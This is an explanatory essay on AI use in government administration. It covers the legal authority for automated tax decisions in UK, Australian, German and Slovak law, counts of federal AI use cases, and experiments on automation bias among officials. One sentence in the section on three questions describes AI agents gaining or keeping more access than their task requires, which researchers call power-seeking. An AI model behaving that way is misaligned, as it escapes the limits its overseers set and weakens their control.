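# AI systems in public administration: power-seeking, responsibility and the rule of law

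## What the rule of law asks of public decisions, and what AI now does in government

Public administration is the part of government that applies general laws to particular people. Its officials assess taxes, pay benefits, issue licences and choose whom to inspect. They have used computers for decades, and in the past decade or so many authorities have added artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Some of these systems pick out tax returns for an inspector to examine. Others summarise medical files or answer citizens' questions, and newer ones carry out sequences of steps without an official directing each one. Lawyers judge all of them against the rule of law, the ideal that those who govern act under law that people can know, rely on and enforce against them.

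### A benefit refusal

Suppose a woman in England applies for a disability benefit and the department turns her down. The refusal is an administrative decision, an act by which a public authority settles someone's rights, duties or benefits in a particular case. Parliament gave the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions the power to make this decision, but the minister never sees the file. A civil servant decides in the minister's name.

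Regulations list the everyday activities that civil servant must look at, such as preparing food and washing, attach points to each degree of difficulty, and set the score at which the benefit becomes payable. The civil servant has to weigh the claimant's own account together with the medical evidence, and may not consider anything irrelevant, such as the department's budget. The score is supposed to have a right answer, even if people disagree about it. Other parts of the scheme leave discretion, which is the room the law gives an official to choose among lawful outcomes. For example, an official who grants the benefit also decides how long the award should run.

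The department owes the claimant reasons. Without them she cannot tell whether to dispute the medical findings, the points or the reading of the regulations. She can ask the department to reconsider, and if it stands by the refusal she can appeal to an independent tribunal, which considers the evidence for itself and can replace the decision with its own. An ombudsman can take up complaints of delay or mishandling. Many other administrative decisions carry no right of appeal. The main remedy for those is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully.

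This kind of answering is called accountability. In a widely used definition by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, an actor (here, the department) has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum (the tribunal). The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, in this case losing the appeal and paying the arrears. A helpline that explains the refusal but has no power to question it provides only the explanation. Accountability is internal when the forum is part of the authority, such as a superior, a reviewer, a legal adviser or an internal auditor. It is external when the forum is a court, an ombudsman, an audit office or the legislature. Internal forums usually have easier access to the files and software, but they may share the authority's interest in having been right.

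A forum must be able to understand a decision in order to judge it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this precondition scrutability, which means that outsiders can follow the reasons and evidence behind a decision and identify the official or institution responsible for it. According to Caputo, American law secured this by making agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose information, so that judges could review expert decisions without becoming experts. But this required a lot of procedure. When the US government revised its air-quality standard for fine particles, changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo hopes that AI will make such records much easier for courts and the public to examine.

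### Thin and thick accounts

How much the claimant may demand depends on how one defines the rule of law. Daly (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, divides competing views into thin and thick accounts and tests them on tax administration.

On a thin account, the job of law is to guide people. They should be able to know the legal consequences of an act before they commit themselves to it, which the philosopher Joseph Raz called the basic idea of the rule of law. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller set out eight requirements for this. Rules should be general, public, prospective rather than retroactive, intelligible, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should apply them as written, which Fuller called congruence. If the regulations award a benefit at eight points but the office refuses people who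 score eight, people can no longer use the published rule to predict the decision.

Thick accounts include all of this and add requirements for the law's content. Law should protect fundamental rights and restrain arbitrary power, so a statute should give officials only the authority a task needs, define that authority tightly and include safeguards. Daly adds finality, meaning that an authority should leave a person alone once it has decided a matter or let enough time pass.

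Both accounts include the principle of legality, which requires every official act to have a basis in law and stay within it. Both also require officials to apply the rules as published, give reasons, and answer to courts that ordinary people can use. They differ on whether a bare authorisation is enough. A clause allowing a computer to do whatever a tax officer may do could satisfy a thin account, while a thick account would require the law to specify the kind of system, its purpose and the protections against error. Countries that have legislated for automation differ in roughly this way.

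Most legal writing treats AI as a threat to these ideals. Daly argues that it can also serve them, because a system that finds more underpaid tax improves congruence by bringing what people pay closer to what the statute says they owe. In 2010 the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), introduced Connect, a large data-matching system. The tax gap, the difference between tax due and tax paid, fell from 7.5 per cent in 2005–06 to 4.7 per cent in 2018–19. The timing fits Daly's argument but does not establish that Connect caused the fall.

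Every prediction system makes errors, and somebody has to choose which errors to prefer. Daly expects tax authorities to accept audits of innocent people in order to miss fewer guilty ones. An audit is mostly a nuisance, but in Poland a high-risk flag for VAT fraud meant a 72-hour freeze on a business's bank account, which the authorities could extend to three months. Daly's remedy is to attach no automatic consequences to the flag and to require a person to check the case first, which makes the remedy depend heavily on the quality of that check.

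### What an official can see

How well a person can check an output depends on the kind of system that produced it.

The simplest AI systems in government follow coded rules. Experts turn the law into instructions of the form "if X, then Y", as in a benefit calculator. An official can trace every step that led to a result, but only people who read code can see the choices the programmers made in translating the statute.

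A machine-learning system derives its own pattern from past cases and applies it to new ones. Tax authorities use such systems to score taxpayers and rank cases for review. The official sees a score or a flag, but not how the facts combined to produce it or what prejudice the past cases carried. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk system that used nationality as an input marked the claims of at least 11,000 non-Dutch parents as fraudulent. Daly reports a suspicion that the system also learned from officials' own targeting of certain nationalities, so that each round of checks reinforced that targeting in the next.

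Engineers have built tools that explain such scores afterwards, for instance by varying one input at a time and seeing how the score changes. These tools reconstruct the process from outside. Daly concedes that they never reach the "true" reason, but argues that courts face the same problem with people, since a judge who suspects a discriminatory dismissal has to infer the employer's motive from testimony and documents. The comparison is fair for motive, but the claimant also needs a reason that the law recognises, and a statistical resemblance to past fraudsters is not a finding of fraud. Daly reports a consensus among scholars against using opaque models for decisions that directly determine a person's rights.

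Language models generate text from patterns in a very large body of writing. The official sees a fluent summary, answer or draft, but cannot see what the model left out of the file or whether a given sentence rests on any source. Older chatbots predict what the user is asking and return an answer that staff wrote in advance, so they can return the wrong answer but, unlike generative chatbots, cannot produce a rule that does not exist. The practical gains are still large. Daly reports that AVIVA, a Spanish chatbot for VAT queries, cut email traffic by 90 per cent.

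An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using other software, without direction at each step. OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, written in September 2026 by a working group of government officials, describes a person setting the goal and the boundaries and the system working out the rest. The official sees the assignment and the finished work, but the searches, messages and abandoned attempts in between stay hidden unless the agent keeps a log and someone reads it. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) describes agents at the US Food and Drug Administration, at the veterans' department's contact centre, and in the appeals and legal offices of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An executive at Salesforce, which supplies the IRS agents, said that they will not disburse funds or make final decisions, but a change of settings or contract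 could remove those limits.

Real systems mix these kinds. An agent can look up a risk score, run the coded rules and have a language model write the letter, and the official at the end of the process may see only the letter.

### How much of this is in use

The United States publishes the most detailed count of government AI uses. In April 2026 the White House budget office released an inventory of 3,611 federal uses for 2025. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) notes that the Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, and that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report.

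Estimates of the growth since 2024 differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive compares the latest total with 1,757 uses in 2024 and reports a rise of 105 per cent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69 per cent, and its other figures imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. Part of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, but the agency told the news site FedScoop that it had begun listing research projects and that its work had not changed much. The inventory also includes planned and retired systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number in operation or on trial at 1,818, about half the total.

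The figure of 445 probably understates the number of uses that matter to individuals. Until 2025 an agency had to flag any system that significantly influenced an outcome. Now it has to flag a system only if its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the information on safeguards that the budget office requires.

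The inventory is also becoming outdated. The FBI listed 50 AI uses in January 2026, but later that year its chief AI officer said 139 were approved, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau had completed none of the required risk-management steps for the nine high-impact systems it had disclosed as running.

Tax authorities are the best-documented users of AI internationally. OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions, reports that the share using AI rose from 9 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2023, with another 24 per cent introducing it. OECD's *Compliance management* (2025) gives 2024 figures of 64.1 per cent for using AI to assess risk and 74.4 per cent for using it to detect evasion and fraud. The survey behind these figures covered 54 administrations, but neither percentage corresponds to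 a whole number out of 54. They match 25 and 29 out of 39, which is about the number of surveyed administrations one would expect to use AI at all. The percentages are therefore probably shares of AI users, which would mean that around 25 of the 54, a little under half, use AI to assess risk. Daly's figure of 52 of 58 jurisdictions in 2022 is hard to reconcile with either survey.

It can be difficult to establish even whether a government system uses AI, as HMRC's Connect shows. Connect combines records from many sources and looks for mismatches, such as bank deposits far above declared income. Daly describes it as a black-box machine-learning tool that held about 55 billion items of data in 2023 and reportedly prompts 90 per cent of HMRC's investigations. But IFA's *HMRC Connect* (2025) reports that an HMRC representative told the accountancy body that "Connect isn't an AI tool" and that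 it is never the sole factor in opening an investigation. Cases based on Connect brought in about £4.6 billion in 2024–25, against an average of £3.4 billion a year, according to figures that Pinsent Masons obtained under freedom-of-information law and reported in *HMRC finds value in ‘big data’ after bringing in extra £4.6billion*. Ross Martin's *HMRC's big data system bags £4.6bn extra* puts the number of cases at 540,000 in a year.

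HMRC publishes very little about how Connect works. Daly, borrowing from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes this deliberate secrecy from two other sources of opacity: officials who lack the training to explain a system, and systems too complex even for experts. Training can fix the first problem, and explanation tools help somewhat with the second. Secrecy is a policy choice, which tax authorities defend as a way to prevent evasion. Daly doubts this defence because private individuals cannot easily change their residence or nationality to lower a score, and HMRC already tells large businesses the basic factors it uses without any visible harm to tax collection.

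### Three questions

Anyone who has to judge such a system first needs to know whether its influence can grow beyond its assigned role, meaning the tasks, data and powers that the law and the authority's decisions give it. Officials may come to use a score that was meant only as a hint as their usual reason for opening a case, even though no one has changed a rule. An agent might also gain or keep more access than its task requires, which researchers call power-seeking.

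Another question is whether an AI system can itself be responsible for a decision. If it cannot, people must bear the responsibility, but some philosophers argue that no one can fairly be blamed for certain harms, a claim known as the responsibility gap.

Finally, legal rules can remain in force but fail to protect people when nobody has to answer for a decision. In the benefit case, the regulations would not change and the claimant would still have her right of appeal. But if no official can explain why the department refused her, and the tribunal cannot find out, she cannot show that the refusal broke the rules.

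## Finding the legal authority for an automated decision

An examination of an automated decision starts with the law behind it. However accurate the software, an authority that decides without a legal basis breaches the principle of legality, and a court can set the decision aside. The examiner can work through five questions:

1. Which provision grants the power?
2. Who holds the power: a minister, the authority as a body, or an officer of a particular kind?
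3. Does the law let a machine exercise it?
4. Does the decision involve discretion, or does the statute fix the result once the facts are known?
5. What safeguards does the law attach, and do they work in practice?

One outcome often depends on several legal powers, and each needs to be checked separately. In Britain, for example, a person who files a tax return late owes a penalty only if the tax authority first sent a valid notice requiring the return.

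### Can an officer's power pass to a machine?

English law starts from the rule that whoever receives a power from Parliament must exercise it personally. Delegating its exercise to someone or something else needs a separate legal basis.

The main qualification comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a food manufacturer complained that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal accepted that ministers could not personally attend to thousands of decisions, so it treated the official's act as the minister's own. It added that a minister who gave important work to someone too junior would have to answer for it in Parliament. This is why a civil servant can refuse a disability benefit in the Secretary of State's name.

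It is doubtful that *Carltona* extends to software. The ruling is based on a subordinate whom the minister can instruct and question, and who can notice that a case is unusual. Lawyers have mostly relied on two other arguments. The first is that the computer is a tool, so the decision still belongs to the officials who set it up. The second applies only where Parliament has expressly authorised the computer, as it did in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

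### Khan Properties and Rogers

For a long time the tax statutes had no general clause like that one, but HMRC automated its routine notices and penalties anyway. The problem became public through a company called Khan Properties. Its tax return was due on 31 March 2017 and arrived on 16 May, by which time HMRC's computer had issued a late-filing penalty. Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports that the notice contained the words "I attach" but did not name an officer.

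HMRC had used section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970. As quoted in Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*, it allows an authorised "officer of the Board" to set a penalty at the amount that "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". In the First-tier Tribunal, Judge Richard Thomas held that this required a "flesh and blood human being". According to PwC's *Penalties for late filing of returns*, he reasoned that a person had to decide because Parliament had made specific provision for computers in social security law but not in the tax statute. He limited the ruling to this type of company penalty and excluded the newer penalties for late personal returns.

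*Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration* (Nathwani, 2024), a discussion paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies' tax law committee, sets out the penalties: £100, £200, £500 or £1,000, depending on how late the return is and whether the company has missed the deadline before. This left very little for an officer to judge. The ruling therefore depended on who had imposed the penalty, and nobody had to show that the computer got the amount wrong.

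HMRC lost on this point again in *Expion Silverstone Ltd v HMRC* (2018), where the First-tier Tribunal cancelled section 100 penalties because there was no evidence that an authorised officer had decided on them. In Tax Adviser's *An officer and an automaton*, a practitioner recalls a series of earlier cases in which HMRC withdrew the penalties before they reached a tribunal.

Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw then won in the First-tier Tribunal on a similar argument about section 8 of the same Act, which lets "an officer of the Board" give someone notice to file a personal return. The tribunal held that the notice had to come from an identifiable officer. HMRC appealed, and in *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019) the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling. It held that section 8 requires only that the notice go out under the authority of an HMRC officer, even if no one can name the officer.

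Four HMRC officers gave evidence that a team of officials wrote and updated the criteria for deciding who had to file. A computer searched the database for people who met them, officials checked a sample of 200 cases by hand, and an outside contractor posted the paper notices. The Upper Tribunal held that this was enough because officers had chosen the criteria and the computer only found the people who matched.

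Daly describes the cases before 2020 as conflicting authority, and they do differ in approach, but *Rogers* did not overrule *Khan*. *Rogers* concerned a notice, and *Khan* concerned a penalty that depended on an officer's opinion. The reasoning in *Rogers* works for coded rules, because an official wrote each rule. It fits machine-learning systems less well, because officials choose the data, the goal and the threshold, but the model derives the criteria. No British court has decided whether those choices amount to an officer's authority in the *Rogers* sense.

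### Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020

On 31 October 2019, less than three weeks before the Upper Tribunal heard *Rogers*, the government announced that it would legislate. It did so in section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, under which HMRC may do anything that a tax officer may do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same effect as if the proper officer had done it. The section's examples include the determination of penalties under section 100, the power at issue in *Khan*.

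The section also applies to the past. It is "treated as always having been in force", except where a taxpayer had already won on this point before 11 March 2020 and no appeal had reversed the result. Even a thin account of the rule of law favours prospective rules, so the retrospective effect needed justifying. Ministers said that everyone had long understood the law this way. In the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC: exercise of officer functions* (2020), the minister, Jesse Norman, called the clause "a technical measure" that imposed no new charges or obligations.

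Peter Marano did not file his 2012–13 tax return on time. In 2017 HMRC assessed him for £5.7 million in tax and added a late-filing penalty of £574,422, on top of smaller earlier ones. He required HMRC to prove that an officer had been involved. HMRC produced little more than computer records, which the Upper Tribunal found were not enough to show that officers had set the criteria, or even whose computers had produced the notices. He would have won under the *Rogers* test, but he lost because of section 103, which Parliament enacted seven years after the notice to file.

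The Court of Appeal upheld that result in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). Marano's lawyers argued that section 103 only let officers use computers for the paperwork after an officer had made the decision. Lady Justice Asplin answered that the section distinguishes between an officer and HMRC as a body, and lets HMRC do anything an officer could do. The exception for taxpayers who had already won supported this reading, because it would have been unnecessary if HMRC still had to prove an officer's involvement. HMRC now has to prove only that the notice was its own.

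The judgment leaves the position of AI unclear. Asplin noted that both sides agreed HMRC has no computers "which make decisions themselves", and added: "Section 103 is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence." Yet the Court of Appeal also said it was not concerned with whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. The remark about AI was not needed to decide the case, so it does not bind later courts. But it contradicts what some lawyers had assumed. *Section 103* (2020), an article by the law firm Travers Smith, had interpreted the new section as retrospective permission for HMRC to carry out its functions with AI.

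If the remark is right, much depends on whether a tool counts as AI, and the authority's own description may be the only published information on that point. HMRC's statement that Connect is not an AI tool, and is never the sole factor in opening an investigation, would then have legal consequences.

Nathwani also points out that some powers depend on an officer's state of mind. An officer may correct a return if the officer has "reason to believe" that it is wrong, and must state an opinion when closing an enquiry. Some computer scientists hold that a machine can predict and infer but cannot believe anything. A court could rule that section 103 gives HMRC's act the same effect as an officer's, whatever happened inside the computer, or that nobody exercised the power because nobody formed the belief. Nathwani recommends that Parliament settle the matter by expressly authorising AI.

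### Can there be a decision without a mind?

An Australian court faced a version of this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid the sum, but the tax office later demanded more interest and explained that the letter had been a mistake. An officer had typed details into a system that produced letters from a bulk template, and had never decided to waive the interest.

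The Full Federal Court found for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward sign of that conclusion. They considered the letter to be only the outward sign. They also considered the facts unusual and did not expect the ruling to cause wide uncertainty.

Justice Kerr dissented. Departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he thought the legal idea of a decision had to change with the way decisions were made. He also said an authority should not be able to disown something it had issued in the form of a decision because of what its officer had or had not been thinking. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal.

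*Khan* and *Pintarich* both require a human mind to have made the decision. Because no person had done so in either case, the company in *Khan* escaped a penalty, but Mr Pintarich lost a concession. The majority's test in *Pintarich* could also weaken judicial review, because the main Australian statute on judicial review gives people a right to challenge decisions. If a machine's refusal is not a decision, the person refused has to find another way to bring the case to court. For these reasons, the dissent seems the better guide for automated systems. The recipient of an official letter cannot know what happened inside the authority, and the authority is the party that can prevent the mistake. EU law has moved closer to Justice Kerr's view. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated even a credit score as a decision where a lender relied heavily on it.

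Some Australian statutes avoid the problem in particular fields. The Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, treats their output as the minister's own decision, and allows the minister to substitute a more favourable one if the program malfunctioned. Australia has no general rule of this kind. The royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme, recommended a common framework, and the government consulted on one in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. People will be able to use these disclosures to find out about automation, but not to find out whether a particular statute permits it.

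### Germany: a rule for each kind of automation

Germany's general rule on fully automated decisions, passed in 2016, is section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may issue such a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment when the law uses an open concept, such as a candidate's suitability for a post, and leaves the authority the final judgement on whether someone meets it. The rule excludes both kinds of decision on the view that weighing an individual's circumstances requires a person.

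English law has no such exclusion, but an older doctrine restricts some of the same decisions. An authority with discretion may adopt a policy, but it must remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. Nathwani explains that conventional software cannot do this because a program of coded rules cannot take account of a fact that its programmers did not anticipate. If such a program makes a discretionary decision by itself, and nobody reads what the applicant wrote in the box for other information, the authority has probably broken the English rule.

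Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, a separate statute for tax matters, lets German tax offices issue, correct and cancel tax assessments by fully automated means, as long as nothing about the case calls for an official. A taxpayer can trigger that exception by writing in the return's field for additional information, and an official must then handle the case. Unlike section 35a, the provision does not expressly exclude discretion, and difficult cases are meant to reach an official through the exception.

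Section 88(5) of the Code deals with risk systems, which decide which returns deserve a closer look. Daly lists the four safeguards that it requires:

- The system must pick enough cases at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must examine the cases that the system flags.
- Officials must be able to select cases for themselves.
- The authority must check regularly whether the system is achieving its purpose.

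The random cases are probably the most valuable of these, because they show an authority what it would miss by auditing only flagged returns, and whether flagged returns are wrong more often than others. An auditor can test compliance by asking how many random cases officials examined last year, how often those turned out to be wrong, and how that rate compares with the rate among flagged cases. The safeguard is not working if nobody can produce these figures.

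The German scheme has a significant gap. The same subsection forbids publishing details about the risk system if this "could jeopardise the consistency and lawfulness of taxation", so taxpayers can read what the safeguards are but may never learn how the system produced a score.

### Slovakia: permission to collect is not permission to score

The German provisions govern when a computer may decide. A Slovak case shows that an authority can need legal permission well before any decision is made. Under a system called eKasa, electronic cash registers send sales data to the tax authority. The authority also ran the data through an algorithm that gave businesses risk scores, and used the scores to choose whom to audit. The Constitutional Court gave the judgment, though Daly attributes it to that court in one place and to the Supreme Court in another. *Error 404*, an article in the legal journal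 *eucrim* written before the EU adopted its AI Act, also names the Constitutional Court.

The court accepted that the law required businesses to send the data, but held that it did not permit the authority to process the data by algorithm. Such processing interfered with a constitutional right to informational self-determination, meaning control over information about oneself. A statute permitting such an interference must give citizens an adequate indication of when and how the authority may act, but the legislation did not specify how the authority would process the data. The court also expected the legislature to have debated and expressly approved the interference.

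The legislation also failed because it lacked safeguards against abuse and error. The court required these safeguards to be effective in practice, which may mean giving supervisors sufficient legal powers, money and tools of control. An oversight body with no staff able to inspect an algorithm would not meet this standard. The requirement applied to the processing itself, whether or not an audit followed, and to non-personal as well as personal data.

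### One risk tool under three laws

Suppose three tax authorities buy the same product. It takes sales data from every shop's cash register, compares each shop with similar ones, and uses machine learning to score each shop's risk of having undeclared income. Officials then audit the shops with the highest scores.

In the UK the tool would probably survive a challenge based on legal authority alone. An officer has the power to open an enquiry, and if the officer looks at the score and then decides, the tool is just an aid. HMRC has used Connect since 2010 without any statute that mentions it. Daly reads section 103 as also allowing HMRC to let the software open enquiries by itself, for periods reaching back up to 20 years where HMRC suspects fraud, and the wording is wide enough. After *Marano* a shopkeeper could reply that the section does not cover AI, and nobody can say with confidence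 who would win. The shopkeeper might have more success with data-protection law, which gives people rights against significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

Section 88(5) would give the German authority a clear legal basis for the scoring, but the authority would have to add a random sample and regular reviews, and officials would have to examine each flagged shop. The software could not order an audit on its own. For shops with low scores, section 155(4) would allow the computer to issue the assessment with no official involved. If a shopkeeper asked what had produced a high score, the authority would probably refuse to say.

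In Slovakia the authority could collect the data but needed a further statute to run the tool on it. Having a careful official at the end of the process would not remove that need, because the scoring itself interferes with people's rights. The new statute would have to describe the processing and provide for effective supervision.

An examiner would therefore ask for different documents in each country. In the UK, the examiner would ask for evidence of who or what opened the enquiry, in Germany for the results of the random sample, and in Slovakia for the provision on algorithmic processing and the supervisor's budget and inspection reports.

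### Is general authority enough?

Supporters of the British approach can point out that section 103 changes who may act but not the limits on the action. A penalty is still due only if the return was late, the amount has to match the statute, and the taxpayer keeps the right of appeal. The old requirement did little to protect people from mistakes. Marano did not deny that the notices came from HMRC, and the First-tier Tribunal recorded no dispute that the penalties matched the statute. A general clause also lasts longer. The 1970 Act assumed a paper-based system, and a statute that named today's technology could become outdated much faster.

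This is a good argument where the law fixes the result. Anyone with the filing date and the statute can check whether a £100 penalty is correct, so it matters little whether a person or a program imposed it.

The argument is much weaker for discretionary powers and risk scores. Two officers with the same power to open enquiries may lawfully use it quite differently, so a taxpayer's treatment depends on how the authority exercises its discretion. If a model takes over that choice, practice can change for millions of people without any change to the legal limits. A court can enforce those limits only if someone brings a case, which is difficult for people who don't know that a machine selected them or what information it used. *Marano* adds to the difficulty because HMRC no longer has to prove in each case that an officer set the criteria.

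The case for explicit legislation is that it forces someone to answer such questions in public before the system starts. Nathwani wants a statute permitting AI in tax decisions, along with enforceable rules on where HMRC may not use it. *Governing AI in Tax Administration* (Shams, 2026) compares British, Dutch and European human-rights law and finds four shared minimum requirements: the law must expressly authorise the system, people must be able to understand how the authority uses it, officials must exercise real oversight, and anyone wronged by its use must have an effective remedy. According to Shams, section 103 authorises automation without meeting these requirements, and existing safeguards are scattered across several areas of law.

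But explicit legislation has a mixed record. The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI had its own legislation, but a court struck it down because the rules disclosed too little about how the system worked. Germany has a detailed code, but it keeps the workings of its risk systems secret from the people they score. Daly found that even in Slovakia neither statutes nor official guidance explained how the tax authority uses AI. *Error 404* counts at least 70 AI systems in the tax administrations of 18 EU countries and reports that most administrations using them for enforcement have no specific legal basis. A legislature can also debate a system badly, or approve it based on a description that is out of date a year later.

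On balance, a general clause is adequate for decisions that anyone can recompute from the statute. For a system that scores people or exercises discretion, the law should name the function, state what the system may be used for and require checks that produce figures, like the German random sample. It need not specify the type of algorithm. This would address the concern about outdated statutes and give courts definite requirements to enforce.

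Britain may be moving in this direction. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. In a passage quoted on the Yale blog *Notice & Comment*, the commission calls creating a coherent framework "the most significant current challenge in public law". According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, the commission still sees no answer to the basic question of whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a given statutory function. New Zealand's justice minister ordered a similar review in April 2026 because, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use such systems lawfully and consistently.

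## Measuring how much of the decision the system makes

The British and German rules on risk scores both assume that officials can reach a different conclusion from the software and sometimes do. If officials accept almost every output, the software makes the decisions in practice, even if the authority calls it advisory.

### When a score counts as the decision

In the EU, this can make the system unlawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities will usually have to rely on such a law.

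In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether an organisation can avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

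The Court held that calculating the score could itself count as the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the banks drew "strongly" on the score, it affected OQ significantly. No human had taken part in producing the score. The Court also feared a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not do so because it generally did not know how the score was calculated.

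According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal commentary, the ruling depends on the factual finding about how banks used the score. The Court did not say what percentage would count as drawing strongly on the score. A claimant relying on the judgment therefore needs figures on how often officials follow the tool, and usually only the authority has them.

The ruling may also be harder to apply to a public authority that both produces the score and makes the decision, because the Court's argument about a gap in protection concerned information split between two organisations. Within one authority, the dispute is more likely to be about whether the official's review was real. Whether Article 22 applies also depends on the effect on the person. A flag that stops a payment is probably significant enough, but one that only leads an official to open a file may not be.

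The UK has moved away from the EU model. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, describes the new approach as a right of challenge with safeguards instead of a prohibition with exceptions. The test is whether a decision had "no meaningful human involvement". The Data Protection Act's rules for law enforcement, for example, use this wording (*Automated individual decisionmaking*, 2018), which took full effect there in February 2026. Approving a system's output without real review should not count as meaningful involvement, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

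### Why officials accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on people before testing language models, distinguishes two kinds of error. An official makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for instance by refusing a valid claim because the tool flagged it. An official makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the tool raised no flag. Errors of omission are harder for an authority to notice, since officials rarely look at unflagged files.

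Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that deadlines and productivity targets can make it rational for officials to defer to an AI tool. An officer can close the file by agreeing with the tool, but disagreeing may mean looking for evidence, writing an explanation and taking the blame if the tool turns out to be right. In Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. A test in the first week of use could therefore overstate how vigilant reviewers will be a year later.

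Language models may add to the problem because they supply a fluent explanation with each answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that such explanations make advice seem more credible. The official may then judge the advice by how well it reads, which reveals little about whether it matches the file.

### What the experiments found

The best-known experiments on this question in public administration did not find automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first study, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

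The second study also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggested the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

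These results are only partly reassuring. The studies tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, so participants could have deferred too much to both.

Experiments with language models in this field are still rare. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. They help people apply for food assistance but do not decide the claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent.

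The chatbots helped on average. Caseworkers without one answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, and those with the best chatbots scored 27 percentage points higher. To measure the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers looked separately at 35 questions on which some participants had seen one.

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% correct | 29.7% | 85.4% |
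| Medium | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone. These figures imply that a chatbot has to be right on about 81 per cent of easy questions to do more good than harm, but on only about 17 per cent of hard ones. This assumes that people react to a wrong suggestion in the same way however accurate the chatbot usually is. That seems reasonable, because caseworkers followed good and bad chatbots about equally often, and their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). The 81 per cent figure is rough, because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

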